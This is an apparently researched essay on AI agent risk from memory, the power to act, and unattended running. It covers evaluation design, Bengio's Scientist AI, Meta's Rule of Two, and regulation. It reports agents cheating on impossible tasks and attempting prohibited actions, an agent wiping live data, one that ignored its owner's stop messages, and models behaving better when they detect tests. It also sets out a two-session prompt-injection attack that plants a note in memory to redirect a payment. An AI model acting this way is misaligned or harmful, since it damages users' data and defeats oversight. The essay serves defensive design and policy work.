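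Some tasks in an evaluation should be impossible to complete within the rules. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The agent also needs a working way to give up. In another study that Bouke cites, letting GPT-5 flag a contradictory programming task for a person reduced its cheating from 54% to 9%. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, but the command was misconfigured, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

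How many runs would this take? If an agent fails in none of n runs, the upper end of the 95% interval by the Wilson method, which Li and colleagues also use, is

3.84 / (n + 3.84).

For 300 runs this gives about 1.3%, so eight conditions at 300 runs each need 2,400 runs per model. That number is feasible, since METR's standard evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, although the runs would be longer than METR's.

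Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. If agents fail in about 5% of runs, 2,400 independent runs would measure each main effect with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. The margin would be 3.5 points for an interaction between two factors, and 7 points for how much that interaction depends on the third factor. That many runs would easily detect an interaction as large as the 45.7-point one in FORGE-BENCH, but could miss one of 3 points. Measuring pairwise interactions as precisely as main effects would take 9,600 runs, four times as many.

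The runs also have to be varied. Suppose evaluators ran 30 tasks ten times each, and results on the same task had a correlation of 0.5. The 300 runs would give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and zero failures would leave an upper limit of about 6.5% on the failure rate. Running 300 different tasks once in each condition would be better. In FORGE-BENCH, a single task produced every violation that occurred with the rules in view, which suggests that correlation within tasks is a serious concern.

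Run length needs a ladder of its own, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. If the chances at each step stay constant, the chance that an agent has overstepped its limits within K steps is, in Bouke's model,

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K],

where h is the chance that the run ends at a given step for any reason. The table assumes a 0.1% chance of overstepping at each step and, for the possible task, a 2% chance of finishing it.

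| Steps | Possible task | Impossible task, agent never gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 1% |
| 100 | 4.2% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 63% |

A ten-step test would show little difference between the two columns. If the agent had a 2% chance of giving up at each step, the impossible task would be no riskier than the possible one, so the effect of a long run depends heavily on whether the agent can finish or stop.

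Evaluators could cover every run length with the same runs by letting each go to 1,000 steps and recording when it failed. This would work only if the agent did not know its limit, since an agent that knows it has only ten steps may behave differently. Testing supervised and unsupervised agents at the same lengths would separate the effect of running for longer from the effect of having nobody watch.

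### Rare catastrophes and their precursors

One objection to such a test is that serious risks are far too rare. Even if no run ended in catastrophe, evaluators would need about 3.8 million runs in each condition, or 31 million in total, to show that the rate is below one in a million. Developers have records on that scale, and Anthropic has searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of unintended internet access. But these records cannot replace a controlled comparison, because the runs served other purposes and agents with more permissions may also have had harder tasks. An agent can also do much less damage in a simulated company than in a real one.

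Precursors are much more common than disasters. An agent that causes a disaster by exceeding its permissions must first try to exceed them, and evaluators can count such attempts even when the sandbox blocks them. In one experiment that Bouke cites, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only 3. In another, agents made no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs, whether the model used little reasoning or as much as possible. But they probed the rules more often at maximum effort in every condition, an effect that evaluators would have missed if they had counted only unauthorised calls.

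Evaluators can also estimate the two parts of the risk separately. Suppose agents attempt something prohibited in 5% of runs, and the boundary fails against one attempt in 1,000. The combined risk is then one in 20,000 runs. Confirming directly that the risk is no higher than that would take about 77,000 runs without a failure. But a few hundred runs would be enough to estimate roughly how often agents make an attempt, and a script could attack the boundary thousands of times without an agent.

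This multiplication can understate the risk because an agent may look for a weak point that the script doesn't test, which is why Bouke warns that a and b are not fully separate. Precursors are also better evidence of how often harm occurs than of how severe it is. An agent that makes ten blocked attempts to read a file is not necessarily more dangerous than one that tries once to erase the backups, so evaluators would have to grade attempts by the harm they could have caused.

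Precursors are least useful if a model recognises that it is in a test and behaves better as a result. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that its models may do this more than Anthropic believes. If the model held back equally in all eight conditions, the comparison between factors might still be valid. But an agent with lasting memory and a long run has more chances to notice that its surroundings are artificial. Its good behaviour could then make persistence and continuity look safer than they are.

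## Does withholding one factor make an agent safe?

If serious harm required persistence, actuation and continuity together, an operator could prevent it by withholding whichever factor was least useful. No experiment has tested this directly, but two well-known safety proposals use similar reasoning, that harm requires several properties at once and removing one is therefore enough. One, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, concerns AI that escapes human control, and the other, from Meta, concerns agents hijacked by an attacker.

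### Bengio's three pillars of agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue in four steps:

1. An AI system can cause a catastrophic loss of control only if it has affordances (the ability to act in the world), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence.
2. Goal-directedness needs a persistent state, because a system has to keep track of a goal in order to pursue it.
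3. Removing any one of the three properties is therefore enough to avert most kinds of loss of control.
4. Developers can build a useful system that has no goals.

Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. The system starts afresh with every query, so two identical queries get the same result. Since each property is a matter of degree, they restrict two of them for safety by giving the system no goals and letting it only report probabilities.

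These properties match the three factors only loosely. Affordances are close to actuation, although Bengio and colleagues also count a confined system's influence on its operators. Intelligence is a capability. Continuity has no counterpart, apart from a suggestion to limit how far ahead an agent can plan.

Wiping an agent's memory leaves its goals largely intact, because a goal can persist in the model's training or in its prompt. Step 2 is therefore not an argument for withholding memory. The paper's example of a goal-directed system is a chess program, which plays to win whether or not it has a record of its last game. A nightly job that starts from the same written prompt also has a goal but no memory.

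Step 3 depends on how easily someone could restore the missing property. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could do this by asking Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, adding the resulting observations to the next query, and repeating. This is the ordinary agent loop, with the harness supplying the goal, the tools and the memory.

Critics pressed this point when the paper's summary appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One commenter noted that an AI that only rates chess moves becomes a player as soon as somebody plays the moves it rates best. A defender replied that a dangerous agent selects its outputs to bring about an outcome, and would change them if people tried to prevent it. A truthful predictor does neither, the defender argued, so acting on its answers does not make it such an agent.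 But the defender conceded that the right software around the model could "in principle easily produce dangerous agency".

The reply is a good reason to prefer a predictor to an agent, but the concession matters more here because operators add software around the model. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the related worry that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might describe a plan that includes building an agent. A filter on its answers could withhold such a plan if it detected the danger.

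Bengio's position has since moved towards agents. In April 2026, he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the world is demanding agents, and that his next step after a safety filter would be an agentic Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) places any agency the system needs in separate code that people can audit. Before this code releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much the answer would raise the odds of harm compared with giving none. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

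The July paper also gives a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues define R by sorting randomly initialised predictors by their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers are small but do not measure them. They expect C to be small mainly because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. They now describe the absence of memory between queries as only "a further mitigation".

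The bound applies to harms that need many coordinated errors or very large errors. It does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, prompt injection or agents built on the predictor. Persistence, actuation and continuity are all added by the code around the predictor, so the bound does not guarantee safety to an operator who adds them.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with a more immediate danger, starting from the premise that no defence reliably stops prompt injection. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes strong evidence for this. Researchers adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The newer results date from October 2025, but Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices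 for AI Agents* (2026), an industry brief from June, still advises against relying on detection alone.

Meta's next premise is that the worst attacks need three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these properties within a session. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, or the developer must have another reliable way to check its actions.

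Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message with hidden instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. Without A, the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, so the instructions never reach it. Without B, it has no private emails to collect. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft.

Property C is close to actuation. B is only partly actuation, because it covers permission to read as well as access to systems that an agent could damage. A concerns what the agent reads and corresponds to none of the three factors. The rule limits continuity by not allowing an agent with all three properties to run unsupervised. An OpenClaw agent that checks its owner's email every half hour and can answer it would break the rule. Meta admits that such background processes are hard to accommodate, because asking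 a person to approve their actions may be disruptive or ineffective.

The rule does little to prevent accidents. For example, it permits a coding agent to change a company's live systems with minimal human involvement, as long as filters keep out untrusted data. The PocketOS agent could access and change live data, and nothing suggests that an attacker had influenced it. If its inputs were trustworthy, the rule would have let it run unsupervised. Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the threats the rule does not address. This gap is large, because most incidents of real harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue had no attacker.

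Willison welcomed the rule but objected to one of its permitted pairs. Meta's original diagram marked A and C together as "safe", yet an agent that reads malicious text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter to its user's security, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

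Ayzenberg's reply preserves the rule by defining B very broadly. A developer would have to identify every system an agent could damage before saying that it lacks B, and PocketOS did not know what its own token could do. The definition also considers only the user's security. Meta's example of an agent with A and C is a research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites. If an attacker hijacked it, its user might lose nothing while strangers received thousands of fraudulent forms.

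### Memory that crosses sessions

Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session. That works if the agent forgets everything in between. With persistent memory, an agent can obey the rule in every session and still complete the attack:

1. On Monday, the agent reads the web (A) without access to anything sensitive. A page contains a malicious instruction, and the agent saves it as a note.
2. On Tuesday, in a new session, the agent works on the company's accounts (B) and can make payments (C). It reads no outside material, but it loads its own note and follows the instruction.

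*MemHarmBench* (2026) gives a similar example. An imported note contains an instruction to name a firm called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and the agent saves this as a standing rule. When the user asks for a routine summary in a later session, the agent completes it but gives Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. A test that checked only whether the agent finished the job would miss the attack. According to *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026), most prompt injection benchmarks also cover only a single session.

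The security company Trend Micro treats persistence as a fourth risk factor, alongside access, untrusted input and the ability to send data out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes persistence as a permission problem, because once untrusted text enters trusted memory, a later session inherits a decision about authority that no person made.

A commentary on Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), asks whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. Counting a saved note as a change of state would help if the agent read private data and untrusted text in the same session, because saving the note would add the third property. It would not help in the example above, where Monday's session would have A and C, which the rule allows, and Tuesday's would still have only B and C. To close the gap, the rule has to count Tuesday's session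 as having A when it loads a note that came from the web.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a stricter version of the rule. A property stays attached to a session after the agent loses the permission that introduced it, because the agent may still hold what it read. Sub-agents inherit the properties, and an agent cannot clear them by requesting a new session. The scheme assumes that the harness discards the context, memory and caches when a session ends. If an agent keeps its memory, its session in effect never ends, so an agent that does varied work would soon acquire all three properties and need supervision from then on.

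Attaching the source to each memory is more practical. *MemLineage* (2026) keeps a label on each entry, so a note derived from outside material still counts as external in later sessions. The difficulty is deciding how finely to label. As *AgentKernel* (2026) explains, giving every memory from a session the label of the least trustworthy thing the agent read catches every tainted entry, but one web excerpt can make most of the session's notes unusable. Labelling entries individually keeps more of them usable, but an attacker can obscure which source an entry came from. *AgentKernel* labels entries individually despite this risk because a separate list of permitted operations limits what the agent can do if a label is wrong.

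### When one factor replaces another

Withholding a factor also fails when something else can do the same job. Suppose removing memory would prevent 90 harms if nothing replaced it. If an equally good substitute is available in a third of those cases, removing memory prevents only 60.

| Factor withheld | What can replace it | How to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Files, messages the agent sends to itself, or a session that never ends | Clear or lock everything the agent can write, and end its sessions |
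| Actuation | A user who follows its advice, or another agent that reads its notes and has tools | Check the advice, and treat the notes as untrusted |
| Continuity | Jobs that the agent schedules, or many short runs joined by notes | Block access to schedulers, and have a person start and review each run |

Files are the most common substitute for a memory feature. AAIF's *Agent memory* notes that people use "memory" to mean things as different as a file of instructions and a saved workflow.

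Withholding memory from an agent with broad permissions is an unreliable safeguard, because an agent with an unrestricted command line can write notes for its next session. It can also schedule its own jobs, so broad actuation can supply both persistence and continuity. Withholding permissions is more reliable, because an agent cannot use memory and a timer to give itself access, except where people act on whatever the agent tells them.

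It is less clear how often agents use these routes on their own. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* hardly ever scheduled their own work, but OpenAI's test agents improvised a shared message board.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Narrow permissions are the most direct control on actuation. Frontier Model Forum points out that the same prompt injection may do little to an isolated agent with few tools but leak data from one that can access a whole disk and its stored passwords. PocketOS would have kept its database if the token had worked only for web domains.

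Withholding one factor stops the agent from doing some work, or makes it ask first. Frontier Model Forum discusses granting each permission when a task needs it and revoking it straight afterwards. This suits a single repair but not a recurring job, such as updating a calendar every day from new emails, and recurring jobs are one of the main reasons people want agents.

Making actions reversible burdens the user less. A window for undoing deletions, like Railway's, mainly inconveniences people who have good reason to want data gone at once. But some of the actions that Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes as irreversible, such as sending a message, can't be undone this way. A delay before sending lets the owner cancel, but only if the owner checks during the delay.

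The case for spending limits rests on arithmetic rather than experiments. A limit of $100 a day caps an agent's direct losses at $3,000 over 30 days, however badly it chooses. But it does not cap the harm the agent can do with that money. At RentAHuman's median price of $25, it could hire four people a day.

### Controls on what it remembers

Requiring approval before an agent saves anything blocks most harmful entries, but in the OpenClaw experiment it blocked most useful ones too. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) replaces the owner's judgement with a more mechanical check. The harness discards the agent's working memory after each run. To keep a plan for later, the agent has to submit it to a verifier, which compares it with a log of the run. The safety argument depends on nobody being able to alter the log and on the reset clearing everything. Even an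 accurate log may show only that the agent read a claim, not that the claim was true.

Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) recommends protection at every layer: storage, retrieval, the model's use of the memory, and the user's control over it. Checking entries at retrieval is useful because an entry that was true when the agent saved it may no longer be true.

Expiry dates limit the damage from entries that pass every check. If the bad entry in the earlier example expired after ten sessions instead of 50, its chance of causing harm would fall from 64% to 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. There is little direct evidence for expiry. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) recommends a forgetting policy for every file that an agent always loads, but it describes one team's system and reports no controlled experiment. Useful entries expire as well, so the operator's rules should be pinned so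 that they don't expire.

### Controls on unattended running

A time limit on each run does little to limit an agent's total activity if a timer keeps starting new runs. OpenClaw's limit of ten minutes per heartbeat still allowed up to eight hours of unattended work a day. Limiting the number of consequential actions between reviews would be more effective, though the agent would sometimes stop halfway through a job.

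Requiring owners to renew an agent's authority deals with outdated approvals. If permission to empty a test folder lapsed after 30 days, the owner would have a reason to check the folder before a colleague's live data had been there for long. But useful jobs may stop while the owner is on holiday, and an owner who renews everything by habit gains no protection.

Automated failure detection monitors the agent while it works and stops it or alerts a person if something goes wrong. Partnership on AI recommends more of it where the stakes are high, the actions irreversible or the affordances broad, and it counts memory across sessions as a broad affordance. Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and it produces false alarms. For example, an agent might make 1,440 checks a month, with a serious error in 0.1% of them. A detector that catches 89% of errors but also flags 1% of sound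 checks would send the owner about 16 alarms a month, only one or so of them real. An owner could tolerate that from one agent, but not the roughly 780 alarms a month that fifty agents would produce.

The stop has to work without the agent's cooperation, unlike the messages Summer Yue sent. In August 2026, Willison described a case in which an automated safety check allowed a command that started malware. Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malware, but the same check blocked the attempt. A reliable stop should therefore bypass both the agent and its filters. It should also revoke the agent's credentials and cancel its scheduled jobs, or the timer may restart the agent half an hour later.

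### Controls that cover several factors

Some controls protect against more than one factor, which makes them better value when an operator does not know which one will cause trouble.

| Control | Persistence | Actuation | Continuity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sandbox that the harness wipes after each task | Erases notes on its disk | Confines changes to files inside it | Ends background processes | The agent loses useful memory |
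| A person's approval for irreversible actions | Can stop a false memory from leading to such an action | Limits what the agent can do alone | Puts a watcher at the most important step | Work waits, and people may approve without reading |
| Credentials that expire | No effect | Removes permissions | Limits how long the agent can act unwatched | Recurring jobs stop |

Trend Micro recommends wiping the sandbox after every task and requiring confirmation for high-stakes actions. Confirmation adds protection because a sandbox protects only what the agent cannot reach from inside it. A personal assistant needs its owner's mailbox, and a sandbox that contains the mailbox password does not stop the assistant from sending a bad email. Willison therefore advises people who run unattended coding agents to restrict the sandbox's network access and keep credentials out of it, which is feasible for programming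 but not for most errands.

Requiring approval for irreversible actions covers the widest range of causes, since it applies whether a bad command came from a false note, a lost rule or a simple mistake. It is also practical, because such actions are rare. Its weakness is that reviewers may approve bad commands. Frontier Model Forum warns that approval which people click through may create only "the illusion of oversight", and most reviewers in Anthropic's test of permission prompts failed to refuse a clearly dangerous command.

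Adding more controls helps less if they all depend on the same person. If three controls each independently miss one error in ten, one error in a thousand gets past all three. But if the same tired owner approves the memory entries, renews the permissions and confirms the deletions, an error that gets past one control will often get past the others, and close to one error in ten could get past all three.

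## Should rules treat the three factors separately?

An operator chooses controls for one agent, but legislators have to decide in advance which agents need them. A law could impose one duty for memory, another for the power to act and a third for running unattended. It could instead cover only agents that combine these factors. Or it could regulate agents by what people use them for, regardless of how they work. The European Union takes this last approach, and China mostly does too.

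### Binding law

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems that have "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", a system can fall under the Act whether or not it changes with use. The law firm Steptoe points out that the Act has no separate category for agents.

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products or if its intended purpose is on a list of uses, such as screening job applicants. An agent's memory, tools and schedule affect its classification only indirectly. If a provider markets an agent for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the listed uses, the draft treats the agent as high-risk, especially if its functions make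 those uses feasible. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and adding it doesn't change a system's classification.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces the amendment.

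The Act comes closest to addressing the three factors in its rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission advises that a model's "level of autonomy or tool use" can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. These criteria apply to the model, so a business doesn't acquire the duties by giving its own agent a timer.

Memory could also make it harder to comply with the EU AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. An agent that rewrites its own instructions could drift in this way.

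California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and carries penalties of up to $1 million (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). It requires the developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, but only if they could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must therefore plan for catastrophic harm by unsupervised models, but a lack of supervision alone doesn't trigger a duty.

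China's binding rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate human traits for "sustained emotional interaction" and leave out workplace assistants and customer service bots, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). The rules apply based on how a service is used, although a companion chatbot would usually have memory too.

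None of these laws imposes a duty merely because an agent remembers, acts or runs unattended. Other laws may still apply; for example, privacy law may cover personal data in an agent's memory. *AI Agents Under EU Law* matches agents' actions to the laws they trigger, and argues that a provider's first task is to list everything its agent can do externally. In practice, then, actuation determines much of what a European provider has to check.

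### Guidance and voluntary commitments

Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CCM Design Engineer's *EU AI Act FAQ*, the code has appendices on autonomy and tool integration.

Singapore's guidance separates two of the factors more clearly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the actions it may take, from its "autonomy", how far it decides when and how to act. It also separates permission to read from permission to write, and describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every step to auditing afterwards. IMDA gives memory less attention. It lists memory as a component that agents use much as simpler AI applications do, and its examples of new sources of risk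 are planning, tools and communication protocols. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

Three Chinese agencies issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates their definition of agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The definition includes memory, but how strict the rules are depends on "application scenarios and potential impacts". Agents in sensitive sectors face filing requirements, tests and recalls, while office and entertainment agents rely mostly on self-assessment. The guidelines also call for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for users, those that need a user's authorisation and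 those an agent may take alone.

The Chinese regulator's explanation is closer to a combination of factors, attributing privacy leaks and loss of control to agents' "high autonomy and high permission levels", in a passage quoted by Forkast. In November, 20 Chinese organisations signed a voluntary convention on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight commitments, which include security and compatibility between systems, but none specifically covers memory or unattended running.

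US standards for agents are also voluntary. In January 2026, the standards agency NIST asked for comments on securing agents that can change things outside their own system, so actuation determined which agents the request covered.

### Bills in the US Congress

The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 is mainly about capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognition across a broad range of tasks, or could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". *Reason* reported in November that the bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. A new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities; the summary's examples include subverting shutdown commands and unauthorised cyberattacks. Resisting shutdown would keep an agent running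 longer, but it is different from continuity, because an agent can wake every half hour and still stop when told to.

An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, does mention long running times. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, matches human cognition in most domains and could modify itself to evade control. This definition combines continuity with capability, but again concerns what a system could do rather than how somebody has set it up.

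### Three designs for four agents

Consider four agents:

- A chatbot remembers its user but has no tools.
- A coding agent edits files while a programmer approves each command, and starts afresh every time.
- A monitor reads records every night, keeps no notes and can only send its owner a report.
- A payment agent pays a company's invoices every night and remembers the suppliers. Nobody checks its work until the end of the month.

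Under separate duties, any agent with lasting memory would have to let people inspect and delete what it has saved. Any agent that can act would need limited permissions and a log, and any unattended agent would need regular reviews and a reliable way to stop it. A combination rule would require all of this, plus testing before release, but only for agents that can do serious damage without a person's approval. A use-based rule would follow the EU's list.

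| Agent | Separate duties | Combination rule | Use-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with memory | Memory duty | None | Strict if it screens job applicants |
| Supervised coding agent | Permissions duty | None while the supervision is effective | Usually none |
| Scheduled read-only monitor | Review duty | None | None for server logs, strict for judging employees |
| Unattended payment agent | All three duties | Full duties | None for paying invoices, strict for deciding who gets a loan |

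The payment agent could empty the company's account, yet paying invoices is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. A general assistant with the same payment rights might count as high-risk because of how its provider markets it. Conversely, the combination rule would miss the monitor, which changes nothing itself but could lead to someone losing their job if it ranks employees. Rules about the three factors can therefore supplement rules about use but not replace them.

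A law could also ignore both design and use, and make operators pay for any harm their agents cause. This would give operators a reason to control whichever factor matters most. But a company with $1 million in assets has little more to lose from a $50 million accident than from a $1 million one. Victims can also claim only for harm that somebody has noticed and traced to its source.

### Triggers an inspector can see

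One advantage of separate duties is that an inspector can check for the three factors more easily than for a model's intentions, because a timer, a stored password and a folder the agent can write to are part of the agent's set-up. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a way to score the code that runs an agent for impact and oversight without running the agent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from what a model is capable of. If so, it is reasonable to hold developers responsible for it.

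An agent's set-up doesn't show everything it can access. The PocketOS agent found the password it used in a file unrelated to its task. Developers could also redesign an agent to fall outside a legal definition. If a law covered agents that run for more than an hour without supervision, OpenClaw's former heartbeat would have been exempt, because it split its work into many short runs. A law about "memory features" would miss an agent that keeps notes in ordinary files.

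Legislators could define the factors by what an agent does. Memory would be anything an agent writes in one session and uses in a later one, and continuity would depend on how many consequential actions it takes between reviews. These definitions would be harder to evade, but inspectors would need logs as well as settings.

Providers can try to get around use-based rules too, because they write the description of their product's purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines therefore don't accept an exclusion in the terms of service if the marketing promotes the excluded use. Inspectors could be equally sceptical of a provider who promises human supervision but markets the agent as something to leave running overnight.

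### Memory as its own safety boundary

In July 2026, Kasneci and Kasneci proposed treating persistent memory as "a separately governed security and safety boundary". An agent would save only permitted kinds of information, record the source of each entry, and keep sensitive entries separate for each user and task. Entries would expire, and people could revoke them. Evaluators would test whether planted content survives into later sessions and whether old entries cause mistakes. The proposal addresses organisations in general, so legislators would still have to decide which parts to make compulsory.

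Opponents can reply that a false entry does far more damage in a payment agent than in a chatbot, so it makes little sense to impose the same memory duty on both. The proposal partly accommodates this by not letting doubtful or outdated memories influence "high-impact actions without verification", a requirement that applies only when memory and actuation occur together. If the payment agent's notes gave a new bank account for a supplier, it would have to confirm the account with an independent source before paying. A chatbot that remembers its user's favourite films would need no such check.

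However, a rule that covers only dangerous combinations within one session would miss the two-day attack described earlier, in which an agent saved a malicious note in one session and followed it in the next. A memory rule therefore has to cover the harmless-looking session too, at least if a more powerful agent may later read what was saved. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that the research doesn't establish how common memory failures are in deployed systems. That is a reason to start with simple duties, such as recording sources and allowing deletion, rather than requiring a licence for every agent with memory.

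### Who would have to comply?

Rules could assign a separate duty to whoever controls each factor. The harness's developer would be responsible for memory, the business that issues passwords would be responsible for permissions, and the person who sets the timer would be responsible for reviews.

The model's developer is often badly placed to do any of this. Anthropic can't reliably group requests to its public API into whole agent sessions, so it can't easily tell whether a customer's agent has been running unattended for a month. It also could not determine whether the financial trades Claude ordered were real. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg argue for moving oversight to the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents and the systems they use.

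When responsibility is divided, everyone might fulfil their own duty and the combination could still be dangerous. In the two-day attack, the memory supplier might have recorded the note correctly, the bank might have granted only the payment rights the job required, and the owner might have reviewed the schedule. But none of them would have checked whether a note from the web could lead to a payment.

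The EU's draft guidelines partly address this problem by assessing complex agentic systems as a whole. Under the AI Act, a business that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's obligations. Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to name someone responsible for a deployed system from end to end. A law could require this in addition to separate duties, making suppliers responsible for their parts and one operator responsible for how the parts work together.

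### Costs for harmless agents

Suppose there are 10,000 agents, of which 1,000 can do serious damage without supervision. These 1,000 cause 16 of the 20 serious harms each year, and strict duties would prevent half of the harms caused by the agents they cover. A combination rule covering only the 1,000 would prevent eight harms a year, or one for every 125 agents regulated. Extending the duties to the other 9,000 would prevent two more, or one for every 4,500. These numbers are invented, but the extension prevents relatively little harm per agent regulated whenever most of the harm comes from a small group that the rule can identify.

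Supporters of separate duties can reply that some protections don't require new work for each agent. A harness developer can build a page for viewing and deleting memories once and provide it to every user. But someone has to repeat testing, regular reviews and approvals for each deployment or action. It therefore makes sense to apply built-in protections widely and reserve those that require repeated work for dangerous combinations of the factors.

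Use-based rules can burden harmless systems too. Before China's rules on humanlike AI took effect, the chatbot apps Doubao and Qwen announced that they would disable their users' customised agents. Users were also due to lose related data, including access to old conversations in Qwen. The rules were meant for services that offer sustained emotional interaction, but many of the customised agents presumably served other purposes. The companies may have had other reasons for the change, since Doubao described it as a product adjustment.

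### Approval for every action

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action, which would be the most obvious rule for unattended agents. It says such a requirement "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and recommends focusing on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

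Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer restrictions on agents, but its later test of permission prompts supports the advice, since few reviewers refused a dangerous command. Its evidence about how experienced users supervise agents comes mostly from programming, where people can test the results. Anthropic acknowledges that where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it, users may move away from approving each step more slowly or in a different way.

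This is also no argument against approving a few important actions. IMDA recommends checkpoints of this kind for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

Anthropic's alternative would need a stricter definition to work as law. Summer Yue appeared to be in a position to intervene, but her messages didn't stop the agent. Kasneci and Kasneci call such arrangements "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. They suggest testing reviewers with deliberately inserted errors, timing each review and checking whether reviewers can change the outcome. A law could require operators to pass such a test but let them choose how, whether with prompts, delays or an automated monitor, as long as somebody or something reliably stops the dangerous actions.

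It seems best to set strict duties for agents that can do serious damage without effective supervision, and light duties on memory for any agent that keeps information between sessions. Use-based rules would still cover harms such as unfair hiring and emotional dependence, which an agent can cause without any tools.

### Separate tests without separate rules

The case for testing the factors separately is stronger than the case for regulating them separately. To write a rule about combinations of factors, legislators need to know which combinations are dangerous. They could learn this from a test that covers all eight combinations of the three factors being present or absent. A developer can run that test once for each model and harness, whereas a legal duty may burden every operator for as long as the agent is in use.

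A test result doesn't decide what the law should be. In FORGE-BENCH, losing the operator's rules had no effect unless a forbidden action was available, but that doesn't mean the law can ignore how agents store their rules. The ability to act may prove to have the largest effect in a fair test, but a strict duty for every agent that can act would cover most useful agents. Some separate duties don't depend on such tests. For example, people's right to delete what a chatbot remembers about them rests on privacy, so it applies even if the memory never makes the chatbot dangerous.

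Regulators could begin by requiring developers to publish the memory, permission and supervision settings used for each safety result, and to report results for more than one setting. This wouldn't prohibit any design, and the evidence would help regulators write the next round of rules. The EU's high-risk duties for listed uses start in December 2027, which leaves about a year to collect this evidence.
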